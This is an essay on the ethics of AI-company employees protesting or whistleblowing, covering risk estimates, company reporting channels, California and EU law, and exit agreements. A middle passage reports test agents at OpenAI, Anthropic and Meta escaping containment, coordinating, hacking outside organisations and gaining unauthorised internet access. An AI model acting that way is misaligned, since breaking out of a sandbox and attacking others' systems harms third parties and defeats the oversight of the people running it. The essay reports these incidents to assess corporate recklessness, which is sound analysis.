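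An AI company that takes a real chance of killing people imposes that risk on billions who haven't agreed to it. Most of them can't refuse, much of the profit goes to someone else, and nobody can compensate the dead. This complaint applies to any risk that is more than trivial. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who doubts forecasts of AI doom, makes part of it in an interview with The Irish Times (2026). She says that the people carrying most of the risk are not making the decisions, and compares technology executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis.

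Political theory offers some support. Aitchison (2018), in *Domination and Disobedience*, starts from the republican idea that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in her choices and she has little or no control over it. He thinks such domination can justify even coercive protest if those in power are abusing their power in ways that affect the basic interests of "some group or future group of persons", and if their influence is so entrenched that reasoned argument no longer works reliably. If the risk from AI is real, exposing people to it could meet the condition about basic interests. It is less clear that argument has stopped working, since newspapers, legislators and even executives have been paying attention to dissenting staff.

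One objection is that people routinely risk strangers' lives. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission, and nobody could run an airline or a chemical plant if everyone under the flight path or near the plant could veto it.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a way to tell acceptable risks from unjust ones. He thinks we may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly fits this description. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, but pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries and may also drive. Drivers also have to pass tests, obey speed limits and carry insurance.

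AI fits it less well. The companies can say that strangers will gain too, from new medicines, for example, but a farmer in Malawi can't expose an AI company to a comparable risk in return, and no insurer could pay out after a catastrophe that killed most of its customers. Governments have also set few limits on the danger a developer may create. On this argument, the injustice lies partly in the missing rules. If legislators set a safety standard and independent inspectors enforced it, the complaint would be weaker, even if some risk remained.

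Defenders of rapid development also point out that delay leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then result in six million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might easily believe that another year of safety research would lower it by that much, but someone who puts it at 0.1% probably wouldn't.

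The calculation leaves out future generations, and it treats killing people as no worse than failing to save them, which most of us reject. A drug company may not secretly test a dangerous medicine on a town, even if the results would save more people elsewhere. So the harm from delay is a good reason for the public to consider going faster, but it doesn't justify a company making that choice alone.

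### How far apart the estimates are

How serious the injustice is depends on the size of the risk. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", a warning that gives no probability. Newspapers paired it with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Financial Express attributed that figure to Anthropic, but Nolan shows that Hubinger was giving his personal view. Hubinger added that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI much smarter than people does what people want.

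Other estimates differ enormously:

- Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.
- Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, considers everyone's death the most likely outcome if anyone builds such AI with anything like current techniques.
- In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Nolan reports that the figure rose to 10% when the question was about losing control of AI.
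- In 2023, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, according to The Irish Times.
- The same article reports a study of other experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with better than average records of prediction. It gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by the end of this century.
- A project in which AI systems make the forecasts puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, according to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*.

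These forecasts cover different events and dates, so one can't simply rank them. But Hubinger's 10% within a decade and the 0.38% by 2100 can't both be good estimates.

Critics say such numbers are unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. Harford cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tests forecasters by setting a precise question and a deadline, then waiting for the outcome. If the question is whether everyone will die, nobody would be left to confirm that a forecast of extinction was right. Véliz thinks predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

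Some forecasters more or less agree with her. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying he gave 50% as his estimate because he had no clue how to work out the real number. Irving reached his figure in a similar way. *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news report from Glavred, includes remarks in which he says he had settled on a range from 10% to 90%, couldn't narrow it down, and took the middle.

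An estimate like that mostly reflects that its author is very unsure, but ignorance doesn't make the risk small. An engineer who can't tell whether a crane will hold shouldn't swing its load over a crowd. The critics can fairly ask for some evidence of the danger, since nobody can guard against every danger that somebody imagines. Harford sees one way to get evidence. The AI forecasting project also covers smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, and people can observe whether those happen.

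A dissenter who believes in a 10% risk should take the forecasters' disagreement seriously. She has seen unreleased models that most forecasters haven't, but people who fear AI are more likely to take safety jobs, so her colleagues' agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. If she gave her own 10% and the forecasters' 0.38% equal weight, she would get about 5% by simple averaging, or about 2% with a geometric mean. Even a 2% risk to eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, so she would still have reason to worry.

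The disagreement is a stronger objection to her claim that the wrong is *clear*. Rawls's first condition requires a wrong that other people can recognise, so she may not meet it even if she is quite sure of her estimate.

### Evidence that needs no forecast

An employee may not have to predict extinction to show that her company is reckless. A man who fires a gun into a crowd, believing there is a one in ten chance that it is loaded, is reckless because of what he believes, even if the gun is empty. Samuel Marks, a research leader at Anthropic speaking for himself, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. If executives do believe that, they may be acting recklessly even if critics are right that their estimates of the risk are worthless.

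Unlike the gunman, who has no excuse, executives say they are more careful than their rivals. If that is true, staying in the race might make everyone safer. Outsiders can partly check the claim by looking at how the companies run their tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that act on their own, in an environment meant to keep them apart. The agents found ways to communicate, got out and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Singal adds in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the agents also hacked OpenAI's infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

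Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. Garton Ash says agents built by Meta have also escaped and hacked outside systems. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website, and cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" that outside evaluators would consider problematic. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

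Almost everyone already accepts that a company shouldn't let its software break into other people's computers, and that if it finds out this has happened, it should tell the victims promptly so that they can protect themselves. Because this complaint appeals to principles people already share and doesn't require a theory of superintelligence, it is much closer to what Rawls wanted than a forecast of extinction is.

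A single breach could be an honest mistake, but a company is harder to excuse if it knows its barriers have failed and keeps running similar tests behind them. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports at OpenAI before he resigned, called incidents like the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry", given how fast people work. He blames the practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, but in September another of its models gained internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.

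OpenAI denies that it is careless, and says it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". Its executives and Anthropic's have also argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. Nolan points out that the results can be worse when those models do go wrong. The pauses count in the companies' favour, since a wholly reckless company wouldn't have paused. But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, less than seven weeks after the attack.

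On this evidence, staff could fairly demand stronger barriers, outside inspections and prompt reports to victims. The incidents give less support to a demand to end all frontier training. None of these accounts describes a death, and someone could think the tests were badly run and still want the research to continue.

### When a company withdraws a safety pledge

A company's own promises might also give staff and the public a shared principle. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, and removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

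Anthropic's defenders can say that it broke no promise, because it announced the change and companies often revise their policies, and that a pause by one careful developer might only let others overtake it. But other people may have relied on the pledge. Some researchers may have joined because of it, and some legislators may have felt less need to act. A promise to pause is also worth very little if the company can drop it once pausing would endanger its business.

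Voters face a similar problem when governments abandon their manifesto pledges. In a debate in Prospect, a British magazine, one side argued that broken pledges betray a government's supporters and reduce trust, and that protest may deter politicians from breaking them. The other replied that even peaceful civil disobedience is a drastic step. The case for protest looks stronger against a company in one way, because the public can't vote out its leaders as it can a government.

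When a company withdraws a pledge, its staff can meet part of what Rawls requires, because nearly everyone, whatever their views on AI, thinks people should keep promises that others rely on. The pledge also shows that the company once considered a pause the right response to inadequate safeguards, so staff can hold it to a standard it chose.

Rawls's defense of civil disobedience concerns violations of the principles of justice that govern a whole society, and a broken promise is usually a much smaller wrong than denying people the vote. Anthropic's broken pledge is serious mainly because the pledge was meant to prevent a catastrophe, so someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see only a company changing its mind. Staff could therefore more easily defend a protest that asks Anthropic to justify the change in public than one that tries to force it to pause.

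## When internal and legal channels count as exhausted

An employee with a serious complaint against her company may still have no good reason to break the law, because a lawful report might fix the problem. Most theories of civil disobedience and whistleblowing therefore include a last resort condition, which requires a dissenter to have first tried lawful and internal remedies or to have good reason to think them futile. It is hard to say when she has met this condition, because she can keep trying. If the evaluator's manager ignores her memo about the missing test result, for example, she can write another one now and another next month.

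Rawls doesn't expect a protester to keep repeating appeals that have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these can include appeals made by other people. If three colleagues complained about missing results last year and the company ignored them all, the evaluator doesn't have to repeat the whole process herself.

De George is stricter than Rawls. He expects an employee to take the complaint up through management and, if necessary and possible, to the board of directors. He has a good reason to ask for more, because Rawls's protester addresses a public that has already heard the complaint, while some people inside a company may not have heard it. The evaluator's manager may have dropped the result without telling anyone, so the manager's silence is no evidence of what the directors would do.

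This suggests that another memo matters only if it contains new evidence or reaches someone new who could act. For example, a first letter to the board might matter, but a fourth memo to the same manager with no new evidence would not.

A refusal can also mean that the complaint was wrong. A majority that keeps denying people the vote after years of appeals is unwilling to listen, but if the company's scientists examine the evaluator's test and reject it, she may have made a mistake. She shouldn't conclude that the channel has failed unless she thinks the reviewers lacked information, competence or independence. Silence, or a refusal without reasons, is better evidence of failure.

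### What the companies offer

For a long time, outsiders couldn't tell what internal channels AI company staff had. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic became the second major AI company to do so more than a year later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, xAI said it had a policy but kept it private. One AI company, which Transformer doesn't name, sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for companies to publish these policies.

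OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, contractors and interns, and lets them report anonymously through a hotline. They may also go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from reports of safety concerns. If someone reports misconduct, such as an intentional breach of the company's safety rules, OpenAI aims to reply within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. Investigators collect documents and interview people. If someone reports a safety concern, such as a weak safeguard, the compliance team mainly checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline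 for it.

The evaluator doesn't know whether her managers hid the result on purpose, which would be misconduct, or left it out because they distrusted the test, which would make her report a safety concern. She can describe the omission and ask the company to find out the reason for it. If the compliance team replies only that the right people made the decision, she still won't know whether they had a good reason, so she should take the question higher up.

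AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic's channel is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a channel becomes less useful when a company weakens the policy it enforces. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, an employee could no longer report a failure to pause as a breach.

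Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, also wants companies to publish figures on how often staff use these channels and what happens to their reports. Without such figures, an employee has little basis for judging whether an internal report is likely to work.

### California's law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The law protects reports by certain safety staff and sets several rules that affect how long the evaluator should wait (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

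A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must run an anonymous internal channel for these staff and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding a report from any officer or director accused in it. This gives the evaluator a route to De George's top rung, the board, without having to contact a director directly. But a company that releases a new model every few months could release one before the board sees the report.

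The law sets no deadline for the Attorney General to answer an employee's report. He may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. His office must publish anonymised figures on these reports every year starting in 2027, so as of December 2026 staff can't yet see what became of earlier ones.

If the company punishes an employee for reporting and she sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

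The evaluator can also check the report herself for a note about redactions. SB 53 lets a company remove details from a safety report to protect trade secrets or the public, but the company must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. If her company left out the result for one of these reasons, the report should normally include that description. If it doesn't, she has a more specific complaint to take to the Attorney General.

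An employee can't yet rely on New York's RAISE Act or the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The federal act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still a bill in early November 2026.

### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the directive to breaches of that act. Koivula and Koch, in a guide written before the change, gave 2 August 2026 as the date when this protection would begin.

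Europeans can report to a public authority without first reporting inside the company, or report to both at once. Whoever receives the report must give them feedback, normally within three months. A whistleblower who goes to the press keeps her protection if nobody took appropriate action on an earlier report. She can also go straight to the press if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation. Koivula and Koch warn that countries have written these rules into national law in different ways.

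The directive thus contains a legal version of the last resort condition, with a time limit and exceptions. It is a useful model even for people it doesn't protect, because it is easier to judge whether those who received a report have had a fair chance to respond than whether anyone might still listen. Three months is too long to wait for some AI risks, so the exception for imminent danger is especially important.

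The EU's AI Office has run its own reporting channel since late November 2025 (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models can submit documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Other people can use a separate complaints form but must identify themselves (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

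The evaluator could probably use the anonymous channel if her company sells its model in Europe. But the directive would protect her from retaliation only if EU law governed her working relationship, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among the recipients of protected reports. Her main protection would be anonymity, which is weak when only a few people have seen the result.

### Who is left without a protected channel

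The evaluator is close to the ideal whistleblower under SB 53, but even she might not be covered. The law doesn't count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information already publicly available in a substantially similar form. If the model only repeated what a novice could find in a library, she would have no catastrophic danger to report. She would have to show that the model provided more help than that, and that the possible harm met the law's high threshold.

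A colleague with a more general fear has a harder time getting legal protection. SB 53 can protect a report of a danger even if no law has been broken, but the danger must be "specific and substantial". A researcher who thinks the next generation of models has a 10% chance of escaping human control may find it hard to show that the danger meets that standard. In Europe, he would need to suspect a breach of EU law. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer, doubts that even a law protecting reports about public health would clearly cover unfamiliar dangers such as AI persuasion.

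Contractors and former employees are worse off in California than in Europe. SB 53 defines the staff it protects as employees with certain responsibilities, and doesn't mention former employees. A company such as OpenAI may still include contractors in its own policy.

Someone who fears what a company is doing with an unreleased model may be protected under SB 53, which covers risks from a developer's own use of its models. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the European rules protect reports about risks that arise only from use inside the company.

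Staff on military projects probably have the fewest options. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The European directive leaves out national security matters.

These gaps make complaining more dangerous, but they don't show that it is futile. A contractor can usually still write to the Attorney General, though California's AI law won't protect him if the company ends his contract. If he is prepared to break the law openly and go to jail, he can't convincingly argue that a lawful letter was too risky. Someone who plans to stay anonymous has a better argument, because a report in his own name would identify him.

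### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more about the dangers of their systems than they were required to tell governments, and that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

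Companies and legislators have since met some of the letter's four requests:

- **Freedom to criticise.** The signatories asked companies not to stop staff from criticising them over risks, or to punish critics by taking away equity they had earned. OpenAI gave up the non-disparagement agreement that Kokotajlo had refused to sign. SB 53 forbids contracts that block covered staff from reporting to the authorities, but it doesn't protect public criticism in general.

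- **An anonymous way to report.** They wanted staff, including former staff, to be able to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. According to the web page for OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, the company had opened an anonymous hotline two months earlier. California now requires large developers to run an anonymous channel whose reports go to directors. No American law gives staff an independent body of AI experts, and former employees have been left out of SB 53's channel.

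- **A culture of open criticism.** They asked companies to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Some senior researchers at Anthropic have done this without losing their jobs. It is hard to know how safe junior staff feel.

- **Protection for going public as a last resort.** They asked companies not to retaliate against people who revealed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. European law partly provides this. SB 53 doesn't, and OpenAI still lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

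*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes SB 53's protections as a response to concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised. Their letter was therefore a lawful appeal that at least partly worked, though the law came more than a year later.

The signatories also accepted a version of the last resort condition. They wrote that once companies had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first, but until then staff should be free to take their concerns to the public. That was reasonable in 2024, when many of the signatories had no such process. An evaluator in California now has one, so before skipping it she has to consider whether it can work in time.

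### Testing the condition with numbers

Suppose the evaluator sees a draft of the safety report 45 days before the release and notices that her result is missing. She has three lawful channels, and for each she estimates how likely it is to get the omission corrected and how long an answer will take. All the figures are invented.

| Channel | Chance of success | Days until an answer |
|---|---|---|
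| Her manager | 30% | 10 |
| The board's safety committee | 25% | 20 |
| The Attorney General | 20% | 40 |

If she tries the three channels one after another, she hears from her manager on day 10, from the board on day 30 and from the Attorney General on day 70, nearly a month after the release, so only the manager and the board can help in time. Assuming their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (0.7 × 0.75), or about 48%.

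If she contacts all three on the first day, every answer arrives before the release. The chance of success rises to 1 − (0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8), or 58%. So trying the channels one at a time may be part of why an employee runs out of time. When the danger is serious and the law lets her report to an authority immediately, she should usually start the slowest channel early. She might give her manager a day or two to explain first, in case the omission is an innocent mistake.

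Now suppose her manager refuses on day 10 without giving a reason. There is still a 40% chance that the board or the Attorney General will fix the problem, so leaking the memo to a newspaper would not yet be a last resort, even if she feels she has done her part. If the board also refuses on day 20, there is still a 20% chance that the problem will be fixed.

Whether she should wait for that 20% chance depends on what she would lose by waiting. If a newspaper needs five days to publish the story and put pressure on the company, she can wait until day 40 and still leak the memo in time. She loses very little by waiting, so she should wait even for a small chance. If the newspaper instead needs 20 days to check the memo, she must leak it by day 25, before she can hear from the Attorney General. Waiting would then give her a 20% chance of never having to leak anything, but an 80% chance of being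 too late to stop the release.

As a general rule, the time an employee has to try other channels is the time left before the harm minus the time the drastic act needs. She should wait for any worthwhile channel that can produce an answer within that time. For slower channels, she has to weigh the chance of a lawful solution against the harm that might follow if she waits. Philosophers give no exact threshold, and a chance worth waiting for when the issue is only an embarrassing report may be too small when thousands of people could die.

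The calculation shows only whether she can honestly say that lawful means have run out, not whether the leak would be right. The leak might still be illegal, do more harm than good or rest on a faulty test. Letters, resignation and collective refusal are lawful too, so she should ask whether any of those would work in the time left.

### When urgency is a good reason and when it is an excuse

If the evaluator learns about the omission only 15 days before the release, and the newspaper needs five, she has ten days to spare. Her manager can answer in that time but the board and the Attorney General can't, so she may reasonably act without waiting for them. She should still report to both, because that takes an afternoon and they may be able to limit the harm afterwards. For the same reasons, staff should usually send a report even when they don't have time to wait for an answer.

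The real deadline may fall after the release date, however. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company can still withdraw it or block certain answers after release. The evaluator should then ask how soon someone could misuse the model, which might take months. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back, and the release date matters much more.

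Frontier developers release models so often that an employee could treat every launch as an emergency. She would then never have to wait for internal or legal channels, and the last resort condition would be meaningless. To claim urgency honestly, she should be able to do more than cite the pace of AI development. She should be able to name the harm she expects, say roughly when it could happen and explain why a later correction wouldn't prevent it.

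She may also have caused the urgency herself. Suppose she noticed the omission 45 days before the release but told nobody for five weeks. With ten days left, a leak might still be the only way to warn people in time. But she would share the blame for that, since reporting the omission on the first day might have made a leak unnecessary.

Lack of time isn't the only good reason to skip a channel. If the evaluator has evidence that her manager deleted an earlier result, telling him first might give him a chance to delete this one too. She can go to the board or the Attorney General instead. Her distrust of one manager gives her no reason to skip the other channels, because it doesn't show that every authority is corrupt.

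The hardest part is that she has to estimate the chances herself, and someone already angry with her company will tend to think nobody there would listen. Before she sends the first report, she could write down her estimates and a deadline, and ask a colleague who is less worried about AI whether they look fair. If an answer comes sooner or later than she expected, she can revise her estimates without moving the deadline to suit her mood.

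*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for reporting financial wrongdoing had first tried to raise the problem internally. According to the Transformer article, its reporter has found that sources nearly always turn to the media only after an official channel has failed them. This suggests that most whistleblowers already take the last resort condition seriously, although the SEC figure comes from outside the AI industry. It doesn't show that internal channels usually fail, because an employee whose company fixes the problem has no reason to contact the SEC or a journalist.

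### Learning from colleagues and asking a lawyer

Other people's attempts can change the estimates. Suppose a colleague told the board last month about a different missing result, and the directors refused to look at his evidence. The evaluator, whose manager has already refused to act, might cut the board's chance of success from 25% to 5%. The chance that either the board or the Attorney General would act then falls from 40% to 24%. That makes it more reasonable for her to stop waiting for the board, though she still has the Attorney General to consider.

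An employee should give a colleague's failed complaint much less weight if his case was weaker than hers. Directors who ignored a general warning about superintelligence might take a missing test result very seriously. She also learns little from his failure if the directors reviewed his complaint carefully, since they might review hers just as carefully and accept it.

The evaluator may not know what others have tried, because most complaints are confidential. Koivula and Koch describe a service called Psst that lets people store a concern privately and ask to be contacted only if someone else raises a similar one. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information. The evaluator could ask what a sound test of this kind should look like, and learn whether her worry makes sense before she accuses anyone.

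Koivula and Koch also recommend getting legal advice before disclosing anything. This makes moral as well as legal sense, because the evaluator can't claim she had no lawful option if she never asked anyone who would know. A lawyer might tell her that the law covers her after all, or that she has overlooked an authority. For example, AIWI notes that insiders in the United States may qualify for SEC protection, which few safety researchers would think of. If the evaluator's company sells shares to the public, a misleading safety report might deceive investors as well as customers.

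A lawyer can't tell her whether the test was sound or how much danger justifies breaking a promise. He may also advise her to keep quiet because that is safest for her, and such advice isn't evidence that the lawful channels would fail. But a consultation usually takes days rather than months, so only a very sudden emergency would leave no time for one.

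## Which penalties a protesting employee must accept

Suppose the evaluator has tried every lawful channel that could get her an answer in time, and decides to break a rule openly. She stages a sit-in in the lobby, or gives a newspaper the memo about her missing test result. The police may arrest her, and the company may dismiss or sue her. Under most theories of civil disobedience, she should accept punishment. But philosophers had criminal penalties in mind, and AI staff have at least as much to fear from their employers.

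Rawls thinks that accepting the penalty shows the protester's sincerity and fidelity to law. He imagines a system in which a sincere belief that a law is unjust would be a defence in court. He thinks this system might work among very honest people who trusted one another, but would probably be unstable even in a nearly just society. Protesters therefore have to pay "a certain price" to convince everyone else.

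Punishment can also move an audience, but only if people know about it. The philosopher Carl Cohen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that willingness to invite punishment shows "intense concern over the issue at hand". People who watch peaceful protesters go to jail may feel ashamed of the policy the protesters oppose.

### Four meanings of acceptance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four things that accepting punishment might require of the evaluator after a sit-in:

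- She lets the police arrest her and turns up for her trial.
- She pleads guilty.
- She doesn't try to defend what she did.
- She doesn't complain about her sentence.

Delmas argues that only the first follows from the requirement not to evade punishment. Someone who stands trial and argues her case has not evaded anything. Rawls is more flexible here than his reputation suggests. In a footnote, he says that a protester need not regard the punishment as deserved and may contest the charge in court. He adds only that dissent stops being civil disobedience at some point, which he doesn't specify.

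A guilty plea makes the protester's sacrifice more obvious, but a trial lets her explain herself. Piero Moraro, another philosopher of civil disobedience, recommends pleading not guilty, because pleading guilty means accepting the state's description of the protest as a public wrong. The evaluator could admit that she sat in the lobby and deny that this made her a criminal. If she claimed she was never there, she would be trying to escape responsibility, and people would have good reason to doubt the rest of her story.

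Abe Fortas, a former Supreme Court justice, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum think a protester may contest the law only until a high court upholds both the law and her conviction. After that, in their view, she has a duty to accept her punishment. Dworkin disagrees, arguing that a court's ruling doesn't change what her conscience forbids.

The historian Howard Zinn rejected even the duty to submit to arrest. If the disobedience was justified, he thought, the state is wrong to punish it, and people may protest the arrests too. That may be true of a justified protest, but the protester can't be the only judge of whether hers was justified. The evaluator doesn't know why her managers left out the result. Going to court gives someone else a chance to tell her she made a mistake.

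### What AI staff stand to lose

Dismissal is the most likely penalty. It often means losing equity too, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest (become the employee's own) over several years. Someone who leaves early normally forfeits whatever hasn't vested.

A company can also sue for breach of contract and recover its losses. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can add up to twice the ordinary damages if someone took a trade secret wilfully and maliciously. A developer's most valuable secrets may be worth billions of dollars, so even a well-paid researcher might never be able to pay the damages.

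Prosecution is less likely, but the possible sentences are long. The Economic Espionage Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act set these maximums for an individual's first offence:

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Stealing a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner | 10 years in prison and a fine |
| Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government | 15 years and a $5 million fine |
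| Obtaining files through unauthorised access to a computer | 1 year, or 5 years in some cases, such as when the files are worth more than $5,000 |
| Intentionally damaging a computer system and causing serious loss | 10 years |

Not every leak fits one of these descriptions. An evaluator who gives a journalist a memo purely to warn the public may not intend to benefit anyone economically. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the ban on exceeding authorised access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. The evaluator is therefore in much less danger of prosecution if she leaks a memo that managers sent her than if she gets into a colleague's files, though state laws may still apply.

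Section 1833 of title 18 of the US Code gives employees a narrow immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law. The evaluator isn't liable if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity doesn't cover disclosing it to a newspaper or accessing the material unlawfully.

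If she suspects that the omission made the safety report false, in breach of California's AI law, she can probably rely on this immunity when she shows the Attorney General her records. A colleague who thinks a lawful training run is too dangerous probably can't rely on it, because he has no violation to report. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. A company that failed to tell an employee about it can't recover the extra damages or its legal fees from her.

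### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been giving departing employees an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it, according to the reporter Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned.

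One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their units, according to a passage from Vox's reporting that Hasnain reproduces. When one former employee declined and consulted a lawyer, Vox reports, OpenAI instead warned him that he would be unable to take part in future share sales. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff depended on such sales to turn their equity into cash.

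Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI (AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work). He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that the equity he gave up by refusing made up 85% of his family's net worth.

After Vox revealed the agreements that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and said he hadn't known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted that the provision dated from 2019. Vox then obtained documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company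 "near-arbitrary" power to take back equity, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI walks back restrictions in employee exit contracts*. Altman may not have read or remembered the provision, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from them, except where the clause bound both sides, according to NBC Los Angeles. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* noted that it was unclear whether someone who had refused to sign would get their equity back. Kokotajlo apparently still had his, since OpenAI said in its message that it hadn't cancelled anyone's.

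Kokotajlo broke no law by refusing to sign, so he had no punishment to accept. But his refusal was good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose most of what he had. He couldn't have counted on the reversal, so it doesn't weaken that evidence. He was also willing to respect reasonable secrecy. *OpenAI Exodus* says he remained bound by a confidentiality agreement after he left.

The agreements also show how a company's penalties can differ from a court's. When a court jails a protester, everyone can find out why. A former employee who gave up equity to speak could tell people about it, but one who signed couldn't explain why she was silent, so outsiders might have assumed she had nothing to criticise.

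### What had changed by 2026

By late 2026, California had restricted contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting to the authorities, and OpenAI had said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. But some British staff at Google DeepMind were still bound by lifetime bans on criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, resigned in October over Google's military work and published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK, he said the clause made no exception for disclosures that British law protects, and that he had formally complained about this in September without result.

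Google has promised not to enforce the clause against staff who leave, but employees quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* want it removed from existing contracts. One said that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Sofia Liguori ignored the clause when she resigned and criticised Google in public. A colleague with less money or confidence might have stayed quiet, even if Google never sued anyone.

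### When the employee denies the offence

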